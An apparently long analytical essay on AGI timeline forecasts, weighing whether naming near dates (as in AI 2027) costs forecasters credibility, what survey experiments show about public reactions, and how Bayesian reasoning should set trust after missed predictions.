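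Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, gave the main argument for candour in the discussion under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. He argued that people who believe timelines are very short should say so loudly, so that others can treat the problem with the right urgency and so that the forecasters "can stand corrected when it doesn't happen". On this view, naming a date is valuable partly because the forecaster risks embarrassment. A forecaster who keeps a short date private avoids that risk, but the public gets no warning and can't judge the forecaster's record.

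Honesty can also be a reason to warn about a date that will probably pass. A commenter on the 2028 post suggested that someone who gives AGI in 2027 a 10% chance has good reason to make people think about that year, because most people seem to consider it about a hundred times less likely. The post's writer doubted that this would work. Most people, the writer thought, hear 10% as either "it's not going to happen" or "it's guaranteed to happen", so a campaign about a 10% risk would leave them expecting the disaster by default.

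One point concerns what forecasters owe the public, and the other concerns what the public takes away. Candour is a good reason to publish the whole forecast, but a weaker reason to put the year in the title. That year was already earlier than Kokotajlo's own median.

Some campaigners openly accept the risk to their credibility. One forum commenter, who put the chance of doom from AGI at about 90%, was willing to take the damage to his reputation if the world survived. Another argued that hedged language rarely produces urgent political action. But if the public treats everyone who warns about AI as a single group, a failed date also hurts the credibility of people who never endorsed it, which was part of Yudkowsky's complaint.

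### Attacks from outside

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of large language models, argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that people who said AGI was near wanted to slow AI down but sped it up. He says they gave AI companies free publicity and helped persuade governments that the technology was vital to national survival. This criticism would apply even if no predicted date had passed. Marcus's main example is the clash between Anthropic and the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, after the company resisted the use of its AI for mass surveillance and for autonomous drones without human oversight. He suggests that Hegseth was so aggressive partly because the warnings had oversold the technology. He also fears that nobody will listen when real AGI arrives.

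Some people close to the AI safety movement have had the same worry. A commenter under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* recalled a private talk in 2018 by two people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy. The speakers took short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality, because they expected listeners to conclude that AI was worth getting into and to ignore the risk. So the effect Marcus describes is plausible, but he doesn't show how much of the companies' power came from the warnings and how much from their own promises and products.

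In 2025, White House AI advisers David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan were among those who dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as disproved. The year in the title of *AI 2027* was still more than a year away, so they were judging the forecast by the pace of progress.

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* argues that shifting timelines often reflect funding cycles and competition between companies. In its account, AGI must seem near enough to justify investment and light regulation now, but far enough away that nobody has to explain why it hasn't arrived. The paper calls this "deep hype" and argues that it lasts longer than ordinary hype because its promises are set in a future too vague to check.

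This fits some company heads, who raise money on the promise of AGI and often name neither a clear milestone nor a final date. It fits the AI 2027 group less well, because they published their reasons for each change and want development to slow down. The paper also doesn't compare the dates with funding rounds, which would be the obvious test. Without such a test, a believer in deep hype could say that an earlier date was meant to attract investment and a later one to avoid accountability, so no revision could count against the theory.

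### Has anyone cried wolf yet?

The people criticized for their warnings mostly kept their views. For a *MIT Technology Review* series on correcting AI hype, the journalist Garrison Lovely interviewed Hinton, Kokotajlo, Yoshua Bengio, Helen Toner, Stuart Russell and others. He announced the piece in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, which describes them as still worried.

A more detailed reply came from an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum in early 2025. The venture capitalist Sarah Guo had said that people once thought everything from trains to electricity would end the world. The essayist found that Victorian doctors had worried that train travel caused madness, and that New Yorkers had feared electrocution from overhead wires, with good reason after several deaths. But the essayist found no credible expert who had expected either technology to destroy humanity. When a lawsuit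 claimed that the Large Hadron Collider might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, physicists explained why it wouldn't. AI is different because many of its leading experts are worried.

The essayist also discussed the millennium bug, the fear that computers would fail on 1 January 2000 because they stored years as two digits. Programmers had spent more than a decade fixing the problem, and when little went wrong, many people mistook a successful warning for a false alarm.

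The essayist then asked on Twitter for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had already failed, but no reply contained one. The nearest cases were demands for strict rules on models that turned out to be harmless. In 2023, Hinton estimated that AI would become smarter than people in 5 to 20 years, so his estimate can't fail before 2043. The Twitter search was weak evidence, since fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and the essayist's followers were mostly sympathetic. Leaving out calls for regulation also made the record look better, because the public may hear a demand to ban something as a prediction that it will do harm. But the essayist did accept a deadline, writing that it will be fair to say the movement cried wolf if AI capable of disempowering humanity hasn't appeared within ten years at most.

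### Forecasts that were too late

Yudkowsky's post was mainly about the opposite mistake. Open Philanthropy was one of the largest funders of AI safety work, and in 2020 its best-known forecast, by Ajeya Cotra, put the median for transformative AI about 30 years away. Yudkowsky argued that this view, together with a low estimate of the danger, had controlled funding and kept better judgement from being heard. He compared the situation to a sinking ship where, just as a few passengers start to listen to the person shouting about lifeboats, a man in an expensive suit stands up and announces a 10% chance that the ship could sink as early as next week.

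He asked for evidence against his view, and several people offered some. One commenter agreed that a 30-year median was a fair summary of Open Philanthropy's position in 2020, but said it had made little difference to grants for technical research, because funders usually prefer to prepare for short timelines, where they have more influence. Another believed that most of Open Philanthropy's money for AI safety had gone to work aimed at timelines shorter than 30 years, which would make it one of the main funders of preparation for early AI.

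In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, who oversaw Open Philanthropy's AI work from 2016 to 2022, put the chance of transformative AI at 10% or more by 2036 and at 50% by 2060. By the time of the discussion he thought it more likely than not by about 2031. He accepted that his 2021 estimate might count as a bad forecast, and said that Kokotajlo had been more correct in an earlier exchange. But he denied that a bad forecast proves bad decisions. He had regularly asked what Open Philanthropy should do if only ten, five or three years remained, and he thought that some of what people with shorter timelines wanted at the time, such as less work on policy, would have been a mistake.

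Yudkowsky was unconvinced. He thought a funder who says the danger is probably many years off, but pays for some papers just in case, gets papers that do more harm than good. The defenders made a good case that the organisation's grants didn't simply follow its median estimate. They said less about people outside the organisation, who may have heard "30 years" and turned to other problems.

Open Philanthropy had a forecast with shorter timelines before publishing it. An engineer who worked on it said that the basic model existed by December 2021, and that its author then spent a year on new features, feedback and checks. The report came out two months after the release of ChatGPT. The extra work probably improved the report, but it also delayed the public correction until after ChatGPT had changed many minds.

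Everyone can see when a forecast of 2027 has failed, but a forecast of 2050 that turns out to be too late can look respectable until the technology arrives, and by then the time to prepare has gone. Critics therefore have fewer chances to embarrass people who say "decades".

Yudkowsky preferred to say "I don't know" about timelines, but a commenter pointed out that he had implied dates anyway. In 2017 he made an even-odds bet that AI would kill everyone by January 2030, and in December 2022 he tweeted doubts that a child conceived then would live to see kindergarten, which would begin around 2028. He had also pushed back against long timelines much more than short ones. The bet and the tweet were partly jokes, but the commenter saw no reason to excuse a joke while punishing Cotra for a long report. The commenter reckoned that Yudkowsky's implied forecast would prove better than Cotra's if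 AI able to kill everyone and run the economy arrived before 2037, and worse if it arrived later.

### The sceptics' dates

Sceptics have also made predictions that could prove wrong. In an essay from summer 2025, Marcus wrote that timelines of two to three years didn't "pass the sniff test". He listed the weaknesses of language models, from counting letters to planning, and thought it absurd to expect all of them to be solved in 24 to 36 months. That period ends between mid-2027 and mid-2028, so the prediction is still open.

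Marcus's description of AI at the time has held up less well. He wrote that talk of AGI risk only becomes relevant once AI can outcompete human scientists and technologists, and he saw no evidence that it could, except in menial work "like autocomplete for coding". Little more than a year later, METR concluded that AI was substantially speeding up research at Anthropic, so by his standard talk of AGI risk is much more relevant now.

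Other sceptics have made predictions that come due later. *My AI Predictions for 2027* predicts that none of the "sci-fi Hollywood stuff" in *AI 2027* will come true, though people could disagree about what counts. Its prediction that the market for AI companions will at least double is easier to score. In an April 2025 forum post, one sceptic wrote that on 1 January 2030 AGI would not exist and would "still not be imminent", partly because some people with aggressive timelines had been wrong before. This is the loss of credibility that Ó hÉigeartaigh feared.

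The officials' 2025 claim that the forecast had been disproved looks worst. Nobody could have disproved a forecast about 2027 two years early, and the evidence has since moved towards it, though that doesn't make the forecast right.

At least one sceptic has publicly changed his mind. In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews criticised the effective altruism movement in *Vox* for worrying about AI when it could be helping the world's poorest people. In 2026 he called that criticism an obvious mistake in *The AI people have been right a lot*. He had assumed that if the danger were real, mainstream scientists, banks and insurers would be preparing for it. He now has much more trust in the people who warned early, partly because of their recent record. For example, Aschenbrenner projected $520 billion of AI infrastructure investment for 2026, and Matthews wrote that the actual figure was on track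 to reach $650–700 billion.

Forecasters can also gain credibility. They won Matthews over by being roughly right about the direction, even though they got some details wrong. He now works for the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, so he is not a neutral judge. He still doubts some of the community's boldest predictions, such as economic growth of 30% a year, but no longer dismisses them outright.

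## Does a nearer date make people more willing to act?

A forecaster who names a near date risks their credibility, so naming it should bring some benefit. The usual hope is that people who think a danger is close will worry more and support stronger measures against it. Construal level theory, from psychology, gives some reason to expect this. It holds that people think about distant events abstractly and near ones concretely, so an event should feel more real when people expect it sooner.

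### An experiment with three dates

In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether this works for AI. They surveyed 2,440 American adults, randomly assigned to four groups. Three groups read a short text in which experts predicted that "transformative AI" could replace workers in many professions, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. Each group's text gave a different year for this, either 2026, 2030 or 2060. The control group got no timeline.

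Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's, and said how confident they were. They also rated their worry about losing work and their support for policies such as a universal basic income, limits on automation and funding for retraining.

Shorter timelines generally raised neither concern about job loss nor support for any of those three policies, according to the abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). When Menon and Zhang pooled the three groups that had read a date, these people were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but no more supportive of the policies. UC Merced's news story, *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), describes the rise in concern as modest. It also reports that only the 2060 text significantly raised worry about job loss, perhaps because that date seemed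 more credible than an imminent one.

That last result doesn't prove that distant dates work better. One group's difference from the control group can be statistically significant while another's falls just short, even if the two groups gave similar answers. Menon and Zhang also didn't test whether people believed the forecasts, so their explanation is a guess.

The sample was large enough to detect a moderate effect, but not a small one. If the groups were equal in size, each had 610 people, and a simple comparison of two groups had about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.16 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). So a nearer date may still shift opinion slightly, which could matter across a whole country, but it probably doesn't affect the public enough to clearly outweigh the lost credibility.

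The experiment was also about jobs, and someone unmoved by a date for losing work might still respond to a date for an AI takeover. Participants read a single text once, whereas *AI 2027* reached many people through months of coverage and argument. They answered a year before that scenario came out.

Opinion has changed since then. Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, though it had been 40% in 2023. Changing views of AI's pace may matter more. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March poll, found that a slight majority said AI was developing faster than they had expected. These people may find a near date easier to believe than Menon and Zhang's participants did. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment, or to have run one that varies the date of AGI or of an AI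 catastrophe.

### Making a risk feel close

Perhaps giving only a year is not enough to make an event feel close. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a stronger method on two subjects unrelated to AI risk. Participants spent six or seven minutes writing a story about their own lives, while an AI system supplied the opening and suggested how to continue. In the first experiment, with 1,007 people, the story had the writer waiting 14 months for a medical specialist because of cuts to training grants. In the second, with 894 people, a cyberattack on satellites disrupted the writer's daily life. Some participants instead read a ready-made story on the same subject, and others used the system to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity.

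| Effect of writing the personal story, in standard deviations | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| How close the risk felt, compared with the ready-made story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| How close the risk felt, compared with irrelevant writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy support, compared with the ready-made story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy support, compared with irrelevant writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

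The risk felt closer by almost the same amount in both experiments, but policy support changed much more for satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that people had firmer opinions about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellites over the previous two years. Political ideology also explained about six times as much of the variation in people's views on science funding as in their views on satellites. In the science experiment, compared with the ready-made story, support rose by 0.32 standard deviations among people who knew little about the subject and hardly at all among the rest.

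This explanation is plausible but untested, since nobody varied how firm people's opinions were. If it is right, a near date should have changed opinions about AI most when few people had thought about AI, and that time is passing. In a 2026 poll by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 78% of Americans said they had heard at least a moderate amount about AI.

The experiments also showed that a precise detail can backfire. The 14-month wait was both the second most common thing participants praised about the science story and the second most common complaint. It helped some people picture the problem, while others thought it was unrealistic and rejected it. Readers can object to a named year in the same way. In the satellite experiment, the most common complaint was that the story was implausible, and one participant called it "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Policy support still rose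 strongly in that experiment, so a message can work even if some readers doubt it.

Information about people's own situation may influence them more than a date does. In *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, Golin and Rauh told American workers the probability of job loss in their own occupation, and this did change the levels of taxation and government handouts the workers preferred. Menon and Zhang instead told participants when experts expected a change across the whole economy.

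### What the public already expects

A near date can only alarm people who expected a later one, and many Americans already expected a near one. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* reports a survey from about 2018 that asked 2,000 Americans when machines would do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. The median respondent gave a 54% chance by 2028. The respondents' combined forecast reached 50% in 2026, compared with 2061 for AI experts who had answered a question with a stricter definition. So the most alarming date in Menon and Zhang's experiment was roughly what the public had predicted years earlier.

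Some of those answers may have been guesses near 50% from people with no real view. Even so, expecting the technology soon had not turned most of them against it. More respondents thought it would be harmful than thought it would be good, but only 27% opposed developing it and 31% were in favour.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper published by Anthropic, gives newer figures. In August 2026, the polling company Morning Consult asked 10,980 American adults when AI would do various tasks as well as a skilled professional.

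| Task | Already | By 2027 | By 2030 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write routine business emails and documents | 53% | 65% | 75% | 19% |
| Build a working software product | 24% | 38% | 58% | 27% |
| Run a small online business with no employees | 19% | 32% | 52% | 32% |
| Make a Nobel-level scientific discovery | 12% | 22% | 39% | 40% |

These answers suggest that a near date could work as campaigners hope on relatively few people. For Nobel-level discoveries, 39% of people expected them by 2030 and 40% said they would never happen. At most 21% expected them later, and for the other three tasks the figure was 16% or less. These are the people whose expectations a date could simply bring forward. Those who said "never" would first need a reason to think the task is possible at all, which a date doesn't give them.

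Expectations also vary by country and question wording. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025), in *When Will AI Transform Society?*, surveyed 1,026 Swedes in 2024. Only 28.4% thought AI would lead to computers or robots that could do every type of job as well as people, and most of those expected this to take more than 20 years. Oddly, more respondents (33.9%) expected superintelligent machines beyond human control. Many people had probably not thought the questions through, and a near date would have contradicted what most Swedes believed.

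Even people who accept a near date for AGI may not think the danger is near. Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025 for *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), asking separately about AI as good as human experts and AI far better than any human. Respondents expected the second to take much longer, and few thought the first would quickly lead to it, though very few thought either would never exist. The danger in *AI 2027* depends on the first quickly leading to the second, so a reader who doesn't accept that step can believe in AGI by 2027 and still feel there is plenty of time.

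Disbelief is reasonable too, because experts' forecasts change so much. Sarma and colleagues note that the median date AI researchers gave for machines outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 between two surveys a year apart. A listener who knows this has good reason not to change their politics because of a single predicted year.

### Support without urgency

By the time of these later surveys, most Americans already agreed with much of what campaigners wanted. Bryson Gillette found that nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until it was proven safe. These figures may overstate how firm the support is, because the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, published the survey, and respondents read about the risks and benefits before answering. But the Annenberg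 poll also found that majorities across the political spectrum thought the government had done too little. If people already support regulation, a date is less able to increase that support.

A nearer date could still make the issue feel more urgent. This is the best argument for a near date, and Menon and Zhang's questions about policy support don't really test it, because someone can favour a law for years without letting it affect their vote. There is some evidence that people hold back when the threat seems distant. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be made a global priority. In *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 26% of Americans surveyed disagreed with it, and a common reason was that AI was not yet a threat. Many who gave this reason thought other dangers were more imminent. A believable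 near date would answer that objection.

The CAIS statement contains no date, and 70% of the 1,001 voters in a national poll in July 2023 agreed with it, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), published seven months after *AI 2027*, still called the statement apparently the most successful attempt to win public and media attention for the risk of extinction. The statement got that attention through its famous signatories and its comparison to pandemics and nuclear war. The same paper expresses doubt that warnings of extinction, dated or not, will build a mass movement.

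Harms that have already begun may be more persuasive than forecasts. Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today’s AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* describes a study in which more than 10,000 people read different accounts of AI's dangers. Stories of future catastrophe raised concern, but people worried more about present problems such as job loss, bias and disinformation. These problems are closer than a catastrophe in 2027, but they are also easier to verify, so the study can't show that people worried more only because the problems were closer.

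### Deadlines for climate action

Climate campaigners have also tried to create urgency with dates. In October 2018 the UN's climate panel reported that limiting warming to 1.5°C would require carbon dioxide emissions to fall by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030. Headline writers turned this into "12 years" to prevent catastrophe. Large protests followed, but it is hard to say how much the deadline contributed, because Greta Thunberg had already begun her school strike that August.

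Research gives campaigners only limited reason to expect that making a risk feel closer will make people act. Ashkinaze and colleagues note that experiments designed to do this have had inconsistent effects on attitudes and behaviour. They also cite work showing that people who have lived through extreme weather report stronger belief in climate change, but living through a flood is much stronger evidence than reading a predicted year in a headline.

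The 2030 climate date also differs from an AI timeline in being a deadline for action, which probably helps it. Anyone can compare a government's emissions with the required cut. "AGI by 2027" is a forecast of an event, and a voter can't tell from it what anyone should have done by then. Campaigners could instead set a date for action, for example by asking for a safety law before the end of next year. That request would still make sense if AGI came later than they feared.

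### People whose plans depend on the date

Most people who answer these surveys have no plans that depend on when AGI arrives. Funders, officials and students choosing a career often have such plans, because their work takes years to produce results.

The invented forecast at the start of this report, made at the end of 2026, put the chance of AGI at 47% by the end of 2029 and 65% by the end of 2031. Suppose a funder is then choosing between a three-year safety project and a five-year one, each useful only if it finishes before AGI. The shorter project has a 53% chance of finishing in time and the longer one a 35% chance, so the longer project would have to be about one and a half times as valuable to be worth choosing. If every date in the forecast were ten years later, both projects would probably finish in time and speed would matter much less.

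Some funders reason this way, as Karnofsky did at Open Philanthropy. But that kind of planning needs a range of dates with probabilities. A funder who was told only "2027" might drop every project longer than a year. That would be a mistake under the invented forecast, in which AGI probably won't arrive that year.

Dated scenarios have reached senior officials. In May 2025 the US vice-president, JD Vance, told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read Kokotajlo's paper, *AI 2027*, which had been published less than two months earlier. It is much harder to tell whether the date changed anything he did. White House advisers dismissed the idea of imminent AGI that year. The 2023 statement, which gave no date, also got politicians' attention, so the scenario's detail or its authors' reputations may have mattered more than the date.

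A date that changes people's plans can also do more harm if it is wrong. A student who gave up radiology because of Hinton's prediction lost a career in the field, while a voter who hears a mistaken forecast may lose only some trust in the forecaster.

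## How much should a missed date lower trust in the forecaster?

How much trust a listener should lose depends on the chance the forecaster gave the event and its actual chance, assuming the forecaster knew nothing. Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities on new evidence, combines the two.

Suppose a listener has two theories about someone who warns of AGI. In the first, the forecaster is informed, and the chance of AGI by the date is the stated figure, *p*. In the second, the forecaster is an alarmist whose warnings carry no information, and the chance is some other figure, *q*. If the date passes without AGI, the odds move towards the alarmist theory by a factor of

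(1 − q) / (1 − p).

The factor is the chance of an uneventful outcome if the forecaster is an alarmist, divided by the chance of one if the forecaster is informed. If the forecaster gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the date, and a listener thinks it had no chance in the alarmist's world, the factor is 1/0.8, or 1.25. A listener who began with even odds now has odds of 1.25 to 1 against the forecaster, so trust has fallen from 50% to 44%.

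| Chance the forecaster gave | Trust after a miss if q = 0 | Trust after a miss if q = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 44% | 47% |
| 50% | 33% | 36% |
| 90% | 9% | 10% |

Setting *q* to zero is the harshest assumption, but it makes little difference here. The probability the forecaster gave matters far more. The listener's initial trust also matters, since someone who began with 80% trust would still have 67% after a forecaster gave even odds and missed.

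Suppose the forecaster said 20% but a newspaper reported near-certainty, which its readers took to mean 90%. If the year passes without AGI, those readers cut their trust to 9%, which is reasonable given the report they read. Anyone who had seen the original forecast would have cut theirs only to 44%. The forecaster loses another 35 points of trust over a claim they never made, though a forecaster who put the year in a title is partly responsible.

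When a forecast is vague, people can argue about how much a miss should lower trust. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) point out in *Forecasting Tournaments* that "might happen" can mean anything from 10% to 90%. After a miss, reading the phrase as 10% leaves trust at 47%, while reading it as 90% leaves trust at 9%, so the forecaster's defenders and critics can each pick the reading that suits them.

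Most listeners also have a third theory, that the forecaster is right about where AI is heading but expects it too soon. Suppose a listener starts with 40% on "informed", 30% on "right but too early" and 30% on "alarmist", and that AGI has a 50%, 5% and 0% chance, respectively, of arriving by the date under these theories. After a miss, the listener should update to about 25%, 36% and 38%. Trust in the forecaster's dates falls by 15 points, but belief that the forecaster is right about where AI is heading falls by only 8, from 70% to 62%. Dismissing the whole warning over one missed date would therefore be a large overreaction.

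### Hits and repeated misses

When the event happens, the odds on the informed theory rise by a factor of *p*/*q*. If *q* were zero, a single hit would prove the forecaster right, which is too generous, so this example sets *q* at 5%. For a forecaster who said 20%, a hit multiplies the odds by four and raises trust from 50% to 80%, while a miss lowers it to 46%. The listener should expect a hit only one time in eight, so on average the likely small loss exactly offsets the unlikely large gain. An honest forecaster of unlikely events will therefore lose a little trust most of the time. Sceptics will usually gain a little trust but risk losing a lot. Trust in a sceptic who ruled out AGI for a year, against a rival who gave it 20%, should rise from 50% to 56% if the year is uneventful and fall to zero if AGI arrives.

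A single question can be a poor guide to a forecaster's overall accuracy. In 2022, a tournament on threats to humanity brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the specialists 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong...?*. That ratio of 3.7 would move a listener from even odds to 79% in favour of the specialists. But both groups were too optimistic about the price of green hydrogen in 2024, the specialists more so. Over the 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

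When the questions are unrelated, the effects of each miss on trust multiply. With *q* at zero, trust in a forecaster who gives 20% each time should fall from 50% to 25% after five misses in a row, and to 10% after ten. This helps with a puzzle in the LessWrong post *How much should the ideal person cry wolf*. The post argues that if losing the flock is a hundred times worse than a wasted trip to the field, up to 99 false alarms are worth it to stop one attack. But it doesn't want to excuse an alarmist for any number of alarms, so it proposes that people keep and score detailed track records.

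The formula can be used to work out when the shepherd should stop responding to alarms. Suppose a lookout claims a 5% chance of a wolf at each alarm, and the shepherd starts with even odds that the lookout is informed. After 20 false alarms, the shepherd's trust that the lookout is informed falls to 26%, which makes the chance of a wolf at the next alarm about 1.3%. That is still high enough to justify the trip. After 28 false alarms the chance falls below 1%, and the trip is no longer worth making. So if the lookout has no track record, the shepherd should stop responding well before 99 false alarms, though stopping after one would be far too early.

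Misses that share a cause should lower trust less than independent misses. Suppose a forecaster gives SAR a 60% chance by the end of 2027 and TED-AI a 40% chance. If SAR hasn't arrived by then, neither has TED-AI, because AI that beats top experts at virtually everything would also beat them at AI research. The chance of missing both was therefore 40%, and trust falls from 50% to 29%. A critic who treated the two misses as independent would lower it to 19%.

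When forecasters think alike, their misses are not independent. Suppose ten people extrapolate the same trend and each give AGI even odds by some date. If the trend was misleading, all ten forecasts were off for the same reason. Treating the misses as independent would multiply the odds against the group by 1,024, when the right factor could be close to 2. Sarma and colleagues warn that AI forecasters and companies share social networks and incentives, which can correlate their errors. If so, the group deserves a smaller penalty for missing, but ten forecasters who agree on a date also offer little more evidence than one.

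Lifland and colleagues, the *AI 2027* forecasters, gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. If it doesn't, and nobody has deliberately slowed AI down, the formula suggests that a listener who started with 50% trust in them should lower it to roughly 39% if holding them to the 35% estimate, or 26% if holding them to the 65% estimate.

### Why an honest median moves later

Part of what looks like a forecaster's retreat comes from ruling out years that have already passed. In the invented forecast, one uneventful year with no other news moves the median from 2030 to 2031, and a second moves it past the end of 2031, even though the forecaster has not changed their mind about anything else.

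A forecaster's median date for AGI can keep moving later indefinitely, even if their view of the yearly odds never changes. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has the same chance of arriving every year, about 13%. Their median is five years away, because there is about a 50% chance that five years will pass without AGI. If the first year passes without it, the median is again five years away. Even if the forecaster is right about the odds, there is about a 25% chance that they will say AGI is five years away every year for a decade and it still won't have arrived.

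A listener who doesn't know whether the forecaster is right about the odds should still grow more doubtful as years pass without the predicted event. Even if the forecaster makes no excuses (*q* is zero), ten such years lower trust from 50% to 20%, and twenty lower it to about 6%.

A forecaster should keep their 13% estimate after ten years without AGI only if they were sure of it. Tom Davidson devised a method of forecasting AGI for people who don't know the yearly chance. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi informative priors* explains how the method treats each year without AGI as a failed trial, which lowers the estimate for the next year. Counting from the 1956 Dartmouth Conference, when researchers began seriously trying to build AGI, there had been 65 failed trials by 2021.

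The simplest rule of this kind, Laplace's rule of succession, puts the chance of success next year at 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* years of failure, which is 1.5% after 65 years. The median wait is then *n* + 1 years. Each further year without success makes that wait one year longer, so a forecaster who follows the rule can honestly move the median date two years later every year.

Davidson's method can define a trial as a calendar year or as a 1% increase in the largest amount of computing power anyone has used to develop an AI. If that amount quadruples in a year, the year contains about 139 trials of the second kind. Someone who thinks computing power drives progress can therefore expect AGI soon despite seven decades of failure, because most of the trials have happened recently. The forecast depends heavily on the choice of unit, so the failures alone can't determine it.

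### Telling drift from excuse-making

If an honest forecaster's median date can move later over time, that movement alone doesn't show that a forecaster is dishonest. A better test is to pick a fixed date and track the probability the forecaster gives for the event happening by then. Denain and Steinhardt, in *Beliefs Across Time*, imagine someone who forecasts Friday's rain every week, saying 80% each Monday and 20% each Tuesday. The two figures can't both be right about the same Fridays, and after a few weeks an attentive forecaster would lower the Monday one. In general, if you expect tomorrow's news to raise your probability, you should raise it today. Probabilities that follow this rule form what mathematicians call a martingale, a sequence with no predictable movement up or down.

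The invented forecast passes this test. It gives a 57% chance of AGI by the end of 2030. There is a four-in-five chance that 2027 passes without AGI, which would lower that probability to 46%, and a one-in-five chance that AGI arrives that year, which would raise it to 100%. The weighted average is about 57%. The median date almost always moves later, but the expected change in the probability of AGI by a fixed date is zero.

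People can misuse this test by only counting how often a forecast falls. An honest forecaster's probability for 2030 will fall in most years, because small falls are much more common than the occasional large rise. Counting falls would therefore discredit every forecaster whose predicted event hasn't happened yet. Suspicion is warranted when the probability repeatedly falls by more than the forecaster's own numbers imply, with a new reason each time.

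Forecasts that swing back and forth are suspicious too. Denain and Steinhardt show that a calibrated forecaster has less than a one-in-a-million chance of crossing between 20% and 80% ten times on a single question. Augenblick and Rabin's *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* gives a more general test, which is that a rational person's beliefs should move, on average, as much as their uncertainty falls. Someone who keeps making large revisions and is no surer at the end is overreacting to news.

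By these tests, the *AI 2027* forecasters did worse in their early record than in their recent one. Lifland moved his AGI median earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, from 2060 to 2031, even though passing time pushes a median later. By the third or fourth move he could have asked whether the next one was predictable. The later revisions go both ways, as Kokotajlo and colleagues emphasized in April 2026 with the subtitle "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" In November they raised the chance of SAR by the end of 2027 above 50%, which exposes them to an early test that people protecting themselves from failure would be unlikely to accept. But a handful of revisions by one small group can't rule out either bias or overreaction, and another large reversal in 2027 would make overreaction more likely.

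Testing a forecaster's calibration takes many questions. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton (*Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*) that political experts who were 90% confident were right about 70% of the time. A listener who knows this can discount an expert's stated confidence in advance. Suppose the listener starts with 50% trust in the expert and assumes an untrustworthy one would certainly miss. If the expert's "90%" really means 70%, a miss should lower that trust to 23%, rather than the 9% that follows from taking the 90% at face value.

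People can get better at forecasting when someone keeps score. Between 2011 and 2013, an American intelligence agency ran a tournament with more than 200 questions about subjects such as oil prices and clashes in the East China Sea. Forecasts were graded by the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the event doesn't happen, a forecast of 20% gets a penalty of 0.04 and a forecast of 90% gets 0.81, about twenty times as much. Tetlock and colleagues report that the winning team's forecasters were about as free of overconfidence as weather forecasters. They argue that tournaments make excuses harder, because a loser can explain away one round but comes under growing pressure after several.

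Nobody can run that tournament on AGI, because AGI will arrive once or not at all. Sarma and colleagues add that someone who is well calibrated on next year's benchmark scores may be badly calibrated on AGI. They cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI, in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from earlier forecasts that had already failed.

Interim predictions are the nearest substitute. *AI 2027* contained enough of them for Lifland and Kokotajlo to compare events with the scenario's pace long before its main date. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* does the same for Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecast of AGI by 2027. In mid-2026, it graded eight major predictions and found three on track, two open, two too early to grade and one clearly wrong (that open-source models would fade). It also listed the evidence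 that would reverse each verdict, which makes it hard to change the criteria later.

An interim prediction helps a listener tell an informed forecaster from an alarmist only if the two would disagree about it. Rising AI revenue, for example, is consistent with both AGI arriving in 2028 and AI becoming an ordinary profitable industry. Short-run accuracy is also a poor guide to whose long-run views to trust. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-run questions and their views on long-run risks. Good short-run forecasters were as divided about catastrophe as bad ones, so a listener can't decide how much to worry just by deferring to the most accurate forecasters.

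### Experts who say only their timing was wrong

Forecasters whose date has passed often say that the event is still coming. Tetlock encountered this defence while studying roughly 29,000 predictions about world politics by 284 experts for his 2005 book. He and his colleagues list it among the classic ways to protect a belief, along with the claim that the event almost happened.

Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, reports that many experts excused their own missed forecasts as near misses, but almost none offered the same excuse to rivals. Some said the questions covered too short a period and that long-run trends would prove them right. Since these experts held opposing ideologies, most of them had to be wrong about the long run as well. Others said they had made "the right mistake", because it was better to be safe than sorry. When Tetlock adjusted the scores to allow for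 these defences, the experts who relied on them still did worse.

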